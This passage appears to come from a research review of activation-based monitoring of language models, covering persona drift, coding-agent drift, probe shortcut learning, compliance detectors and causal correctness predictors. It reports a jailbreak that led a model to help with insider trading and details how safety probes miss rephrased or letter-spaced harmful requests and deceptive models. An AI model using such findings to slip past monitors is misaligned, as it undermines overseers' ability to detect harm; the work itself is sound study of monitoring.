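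The same vectors hardly predicted how much the projection changed from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). This doesn't conflict with the first result. Suppose that every emotional message leads to a projection of 2 and every coding message to 8, whatever came before. An emotional message then causes a drop of 6 after a coding message and no change after another emotional one. The message alone is enough to predict the projection, but predicting the change also requires the previous projection. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, while noting that the message depends on the conversation so far.

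If they are right, the projection at the fifth turn predicts the projection at the fifteenth only to the extent that the user keeps sending similar messages. In one case study, a jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection dropped. Later requests for ordinary explanations raised it back into the assistant's range. The model then refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. Returning to the usual range made the model safer but did not guarantee a refusal.

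*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that activation-based scores for a model's traits also shift with each message. Users in the study therefore had a display that recalculated the scores after every turn.

Since the message predicts so much of the projection, the axis may add little to reading the message. The study's main results do not settle this question because they do not include a prediction of harm directly from text. They show only that text predicts the projection and that the projection predicts harm. In the role experiment, a text-only predictor would have had an obvious advantage because the system prompt names the role, and the names alone suggest that a demon is more dangerous than an angel.

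A fair comparison would train a text classifier on the first turn, including the system prompt and the model's reply, to predict the harm rate in the second turn, and then test whether adding the projection improves the prediction. Any improvement would probably have to come from the 23% to 47% of the variation in projections that the message vectors did not explain. Part of that unexplained variation may be noise, and part may reflect earlier turns, which a text classifier could also use.

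Measuring more than one direction may also help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses personas chosen for deception and sycophancy. The main direction of variation among them cleanly separates harmful personas from harmless ones, and probes that used several such directions generalized better to new datasets than probes trained on the full activations. Such a measure might distinguish the angel from the demon, although the study detects deception and sycophancy in existing text and does not predict later turns.

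### Drift in long coding sessions

In Lu and colleagues' simulations, models stayed in character during coding conversations, but in *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) find drift in real coding work. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions, mostly software development, with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which read files, run commands and edit code over hundreds or thousands of steps.

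The researchers copied a session up to a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded the copy so the question could not influence the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length and structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully in character). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. For example, the gap can be as large as 3 if a model says it has no preferences when asked after the filler but names Python when asked after the real session.

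Ding and colleagues first tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, using five questions about the model's relationship to coding. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. It averaged 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1, so even models from one company can differ widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5's gap was 1.20, while GPT-6's was close to zero.

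Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then declined slightly. Coding agents periodically compress older parts of a session into a summary, but this did not reset the drift. Over 169 compressions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the judge. The average for Claude Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions was 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed even on whether the average was positive. They agreed more on which models drift more, and all of them placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

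The two studies probably disagree about coding because Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model's tastes and experiences. Such questions resemble the ones that moved models away from the assistant end in the simulations. A model could therefore stay in character while fixing a bug but answer a personal question out of character.

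But the latest message is not the only influence. In the control in *CONTEXTECHO*, models answered the same question differently after a real session than after filler. The specific history mattered little, since shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had comparable effects. Real coding context in general seems to change how a model talks about itself.

The simulated conversations were also shorter, ending after 15 turns, while the real sessions had between 28 and 2,484. However, some models shifted almost as soon as a session began, so length can't be the whole explanation. The choice of models can't be either, because Qwen3-32B was in both studies and drifted in all 57 sessions. Another difference is that the 23 models continued a session that a Claude model had produced. Some of them may have been imitating Claude's style, and Ding and colleagues did not test how each model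 drifts in a session it produced itself.

Naming a favorite language is also not harmful, and a large gap does not imply that a model would help with a ransomware attack. Ding and colleagues found milder practical problems. After the real session, some models ignored an instruction to output only a single command, and some wrote much longer answers. The benchmark measures only outputs, and steering activations along one axis did not reproduce the drift in its scores. A further experiment would have to record projections during real coding sessions and check whether they predict the answers to the questions that follow.

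### Where conversations between models end up

In a conversation between two models, every message is a model's output, so the exchange may be easier to forecast. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They turned each reply into a vector with a text-embedding model and subtracted the average for the topic. They call the result a latent space, but it contains no activations from the debating models.

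When a model debated itself, its last replies tended to fall in a region typical of that model, called an attractor, whatever the topic. Repeating some debates with different random seeds led to similar regions, and so did replacing the two opposing roles with neutral ones. When two different models debated, they tended to move toward each other's regions, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

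One of the paper's measures overstates the evidence that the regions are separate. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, and their models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both sets, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two models that both had endpoints at −1 and 1 would have identical regions and a score of 2, and four of the eight published scores are below 2. The repeated debates and the plotted trajectories are better evidence of separation.

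Ko and Geiping also recount an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Anyone who knew this could have predicted how such a conversation would end just from which models were talking. An internal measurement taken at the fifth turn should therefore have to predict the ending better than a forecast based only on that information.

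The outcome is less certain when a model talks with a human user. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models talking with simulated users expressed a value strongly in the first turn, then moved toward a milder position in line with the user's. The effects of attempts to shift a model's values also often wore off. One of four methods made Llama-3.1-8B favor power over universal concern for others, but the model had returned to universal concern by the seventh turn. A prediction based on the first turn would have overestimated how long the change would last.

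### When a direction changes its meaning

All these uses of a direction assume that it means the same thing late in a conversation as it did at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe reads the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" after the question. A margin summarizes how well it separates the answers:

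margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now scores the false answer higher than the true one.

The researchers inserted two existing conversations into the model's context as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions on the subject of the conversation. The researchers had tried to prevent such reversals by including training examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, but this did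 not help.

After the chakra conversation, the model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. So although the probe no longer indicated what was true, it may still have indicated what the model would say. Such a probe could be good enough to forecast behavior, but it would mislead anyone using it to catch false statements.

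Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. When the model played both sides of a debate, the margin swung back and forth as it switched sides. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The changes also varied with the size of the Gemma model. They were strong at 27 billion parameters, weaker at 12 billion and slight at 4 billion. A measure that is stable in a small model may therefore fail in a larger one.

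They did not test the Assistant Axis, but their result raises the question of whether a projection onto it corresponds to the same behavior throughout a conversation. Lu and colleagues built the axis from answers to single questions and measured its relation to harm only at the second turn, yet they used it to track conversations through the fifteenth. When the projection falls during a long conversation, the model may have moved along a fixed axis, or the relation between projection and behavior may have changed. Asking the 440 harmful questions after two, eight and fifteen turns would show whether a given projection still corresponds to the same harm rate.

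Studies of harmful requests suggest that the reliability of internal measurements depends on the length of the conversation. *ALTSTEER*, a 2026 paper on steering models toward constructive refusals, reports that a refusal-related score flagged 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and 89.5% of those that followed one harmless exchange. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) finds that harm directions built from single prompts are less reliable in longer attacks than directions built from the attacks' final turns.

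*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the default assistant has a higher projection in languages with more training data, so a threshold set in English could mark ordinary replies in other languages as drift. The English axis still largely transfers, since steering away from the assistant with a language's own axis increased harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English one.

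Models that reason before they answer pose a further problem, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode for their experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests on two small open models that the researchers had deliberately altered by fine-tuning. In the one that reasons, internal readings indicated drift while the answers looked normal. When the researchers switched off its reasoning, the drift appeared in the answers too. The readings had correctly predicted the model's behavior without reasoning, but they were a poor predictor of its behavior in the default mode, which most users would see.

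## Tests on unfamiliar data: what a probe has learned to read

Internal readings can also go wrong because of the data used to build them. A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples. If every harmful request in the training set contains a dangerous word and no harmless one does, a probe that responds only to dangerous words will look like a perfect detector of harm. It will then miss harmful requests that contain no dangerous word and flag harmless requests that contain one. This is called shortcut learning, and something similar may explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes did badly on the types of jailbreak left out of their training.

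### How one word can account for a perfect score

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first, k, is 1 if the request contains a dangerous word and 0 if it doesn't. The second, m, is 1 if the request asks for help with something harmful. The probe's score is

q = σ(w₁k + w₂m − 3)

In the training data, every harmful request has both properties ("How do I make a bomb?") and every harmless one has neither ("How do I make a kite?"). The weights (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6) then all give the same training scores, 0.95 for harmful requests and 0.05 for harmless ones, and all three probes have an AUROC of 1.0. Four new requests tell them apart:

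| Request | k | m | Weights (6, 0) | Weights (3, 3) | Weights (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison a dog? | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| How do I get into my neighbor's email? | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| How do I bake bread? | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | | | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The first probe does not measure harm at all and does no better than guessing, but nothing in the training data favors the third probe over it. Most training procedures penalize large weights and would therefore produce the second. The problem gets worse with more surface cues. If ten cues always accompany harm in the training data, the weight spreads evenly over eleven entries, and a harmless request with all ten cues scores 0.92.

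Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the probe is supposed to predict. Some models refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill". A probe that relies on that keyword would wrongly label the request harmful but correctly predict the refusal. Most of the probes below detect harmful or rule-breaking text rather than forecast the model's response, but a forecasting probe learns from its training examples in the same way.

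### Testing on another collection of harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new requests from the same sources, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. On two other collections of harmful requests, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of those in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Larger models did not help, and in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions missed more than 99% of the requests in each collection.

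Both collections contain only harmful requests, so these numbers are recall at one fixed threshold. They don't show whether the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. If the probes did, a lower threshold would have restored their performance.

Further experiments suggest what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was between 84% and 100% accurate on data from the training sources, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to process the text, were 94% to 98% accurate in the three models tested. So telling these particular datasets apart takes very little processing of the text.

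In the third experiment, GPT-4o made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions into different sentence structures, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied heavily on the way people phrase harmful requests. They did not paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way, which would have shown how often rephrased harmful requests get past the probes.

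When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The failure therefore lies in what the probe extracted from the models.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Collections of harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic as well as in harm. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) removes most of the difference in topic by comparing pairs of requests that share a topic and have a similar form. One request in each pair asks for something that would help cause harm, and the other asks for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorized use, and the other for help analyzing it while responding to an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand and accepted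 450, in four groups. For the main group of 70 pairs, Schwarz did the first review without knowing which request was meant to be harmful or how any probe had scored the requests.

The probes were trained on other data, 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca ones. As in earlier studies, each probe was the difference between the average activations for the two sets, but here each request's activation consisted of the highest value of each entry across its tokens. Schwarz set each model's threshold so that the probe would catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests, then kept it fixed. The table shows the results for the 70 pairs, and its last column covers 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions with alarming words.

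| Model | AUROC on ordinary test data | AUROC on the pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | XSTest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
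| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

Other developers had altered the Llama and the smaller Qwen to stop them refusing, but the pattern is the same in the three unaltered models.

The Llama probe would block almost every security analyst who asked about malware, although an operator who looked only at the first and last columns of numbers would think these probes nearly perfect. A low rate of wrongly flagged requests on XSTest also does not carry over from one probe to another. Wang and colleagues report that their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless requests. The two studies used different training data, token positions and thresholds, and neither isolated the cause of the difference.

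The probes did pick up something about the requested action. Within a pair, the harmful request had the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. But an operator needs one threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, and those about lock-picking score 6 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold of 5 blocks the harmless malware request and a threshold of 8 misses the harmful lock-picking one. Even when new thresholds were chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the average error was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

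Schwarz uses the name "Entanglement Wall" for this combination of excellent ranking on ordinary data, a large loss on matched pairs and errors that remain after the threshold is reset. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had fixed in advance, and the other two gave mixed results.

Different kinds of probe trained on the same 200 requests blocked fewer of the harmless requests (at most 21%) but missed more of the harmful ones, catching only 20% to 67%.

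This is why the paper's subtitle calls the probes "Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators". In all five models, the range of typical scores for the harmless requests in the pairs was entirely above the range for the XSTest requests, so the probes were detecting dangerous subjects. Whether to help also depends on the requested action, the user's intent and whether the user has authorization. The request may include some of this information, but a probe can't verify it.

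The pairs are synthetic, and no second person labelled them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw neither Schwarz's labels nor the scores, agreed with 94% of the labels. It judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72% of pairs, so some differences in wording remain.

### Benchmarks that a word count can solve

A benchmark can make a shortcut hard to notice when its test data contain the same cues as its training data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmarks for compliance detectors, which decide whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They compared their own probe, a direction built from ten labelled pairs of cases, with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts and here had no way to apply a rule to a case.

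| Benchmark | Bag of words (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) | Audit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | Solvable from words |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | Solvable from words |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | Solvable from words |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | Solvable from words |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | Usable |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | Usable |

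The shortcuts differ between benchmarks. In SafePyramid, the label can be predicted from the rule's text alone, but not from the conversation the rule applies to. In AIReg-Bench, human experts supplied the labels, but the violating documents are written in a recognizable style. The shortcut in DynaBench's test set is specific to that set, since a word classifier trained on the benchmark's separate training data does little better than chance on the test set.

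Each case in OmniCompliance includes a line about the outcome, such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations", which reveals the answer. When Sadhu and colleagues removed that line, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. The case descriptions still revealed much of the answer. A sentiment direction fitted to movie reviews, with no training on compliance, reached an average AUROC of 0.914.

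Before running the experiments, the researchers decided that their probe should beat the best of several simple baselines, including the sentiment direction, by a significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 subject areas. It did so in 11, which they report as a failure. Its average advantage was 0.027.

### Probes against guard models

The audit also compares the probe with guard models, which are classifiers such as Llama Guard 3. With the outcome line removed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.908 for Qwen3Guard, 0.875 for WildGuard and 0.749 for Llama Guard 3. At the thresholds their developers had set, the guard models caught only 8% to 22% of the violations, but resetting the thresholds on ten labelled pairs removed most of that deficit. Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.158 to 0.804, compared with 0.895 for the probe.

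This comparison favors the probe, because the researchers built its direction from OmniCompliance cases, whereas the guard models had learned from general safety data. In a fairer test, they built the direction from ten other datasets and tested it on OmniCompliance. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, a little above Llama Guard 3 and well below Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, although the two experiments used slightly different protocols. The probe still needs less computation. It adds almost none when the text has already passed through the monitored model, while a guard model has to process the text again.

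The researchers repeated this experiment for eleven datasets, leaving out a different one each time. On the left-out datasets, the probe averaged 0.728, the same as a bag of words, but results varied widely between datasets. The probe was far ahead on OmniCompliance (0.783 against 0.523), but on legal questions it was near chance while the bag of words reached 0.865. Transfer worked best between related datasets. A direction built only from safety data was no better than guessing on compliance data, and vice versa. Thresholds transferred worse than directions, and reusing a threshold from other data raised the false-positive rate to between 77% and 94%.

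### Whether the detector uses the rule

A compliance probe should change its answer when the rule changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested this by deleting the rule from every OmniCompliance case and rebuilding the probe. Its AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Substituting a rule from an unrelated field made no difference either, so the probe was recognizing cases that sound like violations.

They then built 800 cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario gives the answer by itself. In one, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second version swaps the two limits. The two scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each with a balance of $2,500. Simplified checks on the retail account break only the first rule, and simplified checks on the institutional account break only the second.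 A detector has to find the right limit in the rule and compare it with the balance.

By design, a bag-of-words classifier scores exactly 0.500 here, much as the keyword probe did on the four test requests. The compliance probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 in three models, and probes trained directly on these cases reached at most 0.670. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which never receive the rule, were at chance. Latent Policy Guard, which does receive it, was effectively at chance too (0.535). A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first, though the second score covers only a fifth of the cases. The information needed for the answer may not exist in a form that a probe can use until the model has done the reasoning.

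*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for deception: a probe for deceptive intent can miss a model trained to justify its harmful conduct as right, because the probe measures internal conflict, not harm.

### What improved performance on new data

One remedy is to have the model start classifying the input before the probe is applied. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction after the user's message for the model to begin its reply by labelling the input malicious or benign. The probe uses the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction, so the answer the user sees doesn't change. They tested this on three models with 13 benchmarks, training the probe on all but one benchmark and testing it on the one left out. The table shows the average change in AUROC,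 in hundredths, compared with a probe used without the added instruction.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The labels A and B worked about as well as the meaningful ones on Llama and Gemma, so most of the gain comes from asking for a classification at all. The meaningful labels did better only when the operator allowed very few false alarms. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. In Gemma, the malicious examples from different datasets had pointed in different directions, and the instruction brought them closer to a common one. A direction built from all sources but one had an AUROC of 0.74 on the remaining source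 without the instruction and 0.93 with it.

The average gain from the instruction is still modest, at most about four points of AUROC. An earlier study by Fomin found that classifiers lost 8 to 16 points when tested on datasets they had not been trained on.

A second remedy changes which tokens the probe uses. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 20, and a probe scores each of those tokens 5 and all the others 0. The average is 0.1, which is easy to miss, while the maximum is 5. But in a longer text, a harmless token is more likely to score high by accident and raise the maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a collaboration in which Google added probes to Gemini models in public use. According to David and Fomin, that work combines readings from many tokens, using learned weights, maxima or small neural networks. When David and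 Fomin tried probes of these kinds, the added instruction still improved them by 0.4 to 4.5 points on average, depending on the model and the probe.

Schwarz offers some evidence on the choice of tokens. Inserting a space between the letters of a request lowered the AUROC of the Qwen 2.5 32B probe from 0.824 to 0.732, although the model still identified the harmful request in a pair 98% of the time. Performance fell more for a version that used only the last token than for versions that took the maximum or the average. The spaces also made the requests longer than the 64 tokens that the probe covered, so some of the loss may come from missing text.

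The largest improvements came with better training data. Schwarz built new directions for three models from about 3,000 harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories, and adjusted them for ordinary variation among requests. None of the matched pairs were used in training. With thresholds set on the same requests, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main group and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. In the other three groups, they blocked at most 14% of harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of harmful ones. Schwarz had picked these methods after seeing that they ranked the pairs well, so the results may be optimistic. The token positions and prompt format also changed, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

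Training the probes on the pairs worked best. Probes trained on the main group reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.995 on held-out pairs from that group and 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other groups. The distinction is therefore present in the activations, but the 200 original training requests were not enough to isolate it. Another remedy is to keep only the features that have a causal effect on the model's answer.

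Schwarz also ran word-count classifiers on the same data. When trained on the 200 original requests, they nearly matched the probes on ordinary test data, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. On the pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, while the probes still reached 0.70 to 0.86. A word-count classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations to text-only classifiers brought no measurable improvement. Activations helped most when the training data did not resemble the test data, as is usual when forecasting untested behavior, but the probes were also least accurate in that case.

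## Causal experiments: do measures that control behavior forecast it better?

The argument for using features with a causal effect is that they should keep predicting a model's behavior when surface conditions change, while features that merely accompany its decisions may not. For example, a probe that detects only dangerous words fails when users phrase harmful requests differently, but a probe that detects the requested action should keep working if the model's decision depends on that action.

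Huang and colleagues tested this argument by predicting whether a model's answers are correct. They reason that if a model abandons its usual method on an unfamiliar input, its answer is unlikely to be right, so checking whether the model still uses that method should reveal errors.

### Finding the steps of a calculation inside a model

A typical question in their PriceTag task is whether an $8 item costs between $5 and $10. Huang and colleagues start from an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and tested for this task:

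L = (price > lower bound)

U = (price < upper bound)

answer = yes if L and U are both true, otherwise no

They call this a high-level causal model, a hypothesis about how the language model computes its answer. To test it, they need to find where the language model stores L and U. They look for a subspace, a small set of directions within an activation, at the token that holds the whole-number part of the item's price.

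They test a candidate subspace with an interchange intervention, which uses two runs of the model. In the base run, the item costs $8, both checks pass and the model answers yes. In the source run, the item costs $3, so L is false. The researchers copy the source run's values in the subspace into the base run, leave everything else alone and let the base run finish. If the subspace holds L, the model should now answer no, although its prompt still gives the price as $8. The new activation is

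h′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. The columns of R are the directions of the subspace, and multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies within it. Suppose the subspace has a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (5, 2) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run. Their projections are 4.6 and 0.6. The swap changes the base activation to (2.6, −1.2), which has the source's projection of 0.6 and keeps the rest of the base activation.

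Distributed alignment search finds R by keeping the language model fixed and adjusting R until the swaps produce the answers that the causal model predicts. The researchers used 10,000 pairs of questions that the language model had answered correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers located L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12. The model may also answer no as soon as L is false, without checking U.

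### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation uses the new question as the source and k correctly answered questions as bases:

score = (1/k) Σ [answer to base question i after the swap = answer the causal model predicts]

The bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the new question gives prices in lira instead of dollars, and the item costs 3 lira with bounds of 5 and 10. L is false, so copying its value into base questions with a yes answer should change those answers to no. If nine of ten change, the score is 0.9. If the lira sign disrupts the model's processing, the activation may not hold a clear value for L, in which case fewer answers change and the score falls. The researchers check U in the same way.

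They use many bases because everything else in the activation, which they call the background B, also affects the answer. Averaging over B isolates the effect of the variable V on the answer Y:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace, again using only questions that the model answered correctly. The score is the probability of the likeliest value:

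score = max(q_true, q_false)

If the classifier gives a 95% chance that L is true, the score is 0.95. A 55% chance gives a score of 0.55, which suggests that the model has not clearly determined whether L is true.

Neither counterfactual simulation nor value probing needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. But counterfactual simulation often compares the swapped answers with the model's own answer to the new question, in which case it predicts whether that answer is right, not what the model will answer. Value probing can work from the prompt alone.

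### Results when the conditions changed

Huang and colleagues used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides PriceTag, the model had to find the name that appears only once in a short story, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction to pretend it had never heard of Harry Potter. The model fails the last task if it identifies the book a passage comes from.

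They changed each task in two ways that left the correct solution the same, creating ten shifted settings. Most changes lowered the model's accuracy noticeably. For example, rewording the name task lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the predictors were trained only on questions in their original form.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The table shows seven settings. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of the model's confidence in its own words, and the last-token probe is an ordinary probe trained on right and wrong answers.

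| Change | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| City question in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Unusual examples before the city question | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU with a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
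| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

With dollar prices, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907. A developer who chose by those scores would have picked the probe, whose AUROC fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

A probe trained on right and wrong answers at the location of the causal variables fell almost as far, from 0.955 to 0.693. Probing at a causally relevant location was therefore not enough to prevent the drop. A probe trained on correctness labels can still learn features that correlate with correct answers in dollars but not in lira. Value probing, which tests whether the variable has a clear value, fell less, from 0.888 to 0.777.

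Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores depended on how much the change disturbed the model. In the city task, two solved examples come before the question, and the researchers took both example cities from a single country. With cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score predicted as well as counterfactual simulation (both about 0.93). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the predictive performance of the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

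### Where the causal methods did not help

On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model's confidence in the words that give its answer was a better predictor than counterfactual simulation. But its performance dropped to 0.491 on the reworded question, so a developer would have had to know in advance when to trust it. Counterfactual simulation led on the reworded question, 0.772 to 0.739, but the gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

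Confidence also did slightly better on ordinary MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little they know about the mechanism. MMLU mixes subjects such as law and abstract algebra, and their causal model describes only the multiple-choice format.

The strongest PriceTag result, 0.856, also depends on knowledge of the task, because the researchers had to specify which words in a long answer mean yes and no. A version that used the probability of the answer's first words scored 0.624, no better than the ordinary probe.

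A more basic limitation of PriceTag as evidence is that its causal model fully specifies the right answer, so anyone who has the causal model can compute that answer and compare it with what the language model wrote. The internal method would be worth using on tasks where the right answer is hard to compute, but those tasks usually lack a complete causal model. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge can still help, and their result for MMLU with a distracting option supports this, though the gain there was only 0.04.

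Huang and colleagues also found that subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship broke down once that accuracy was close to 1. Some representations in earlier layers controlled the answer almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, if every PriceTag error came from the upper-bound check, swapping L would still control the answer, but L would look equally clear in right and wrong answers.

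### The same methods on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both predictors to a task that no simple procedure solves. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct with a single yes or no. Their verdicts were right 57% to 74% of the time, with correct and incorrect programs weighted equally. The predictors had to identify which verdicts were right.

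The causal variable here is the verdict itself, which the researchers looked for in a six-dimensional subspace at the last token of the prompt. They trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
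| Confidence in the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
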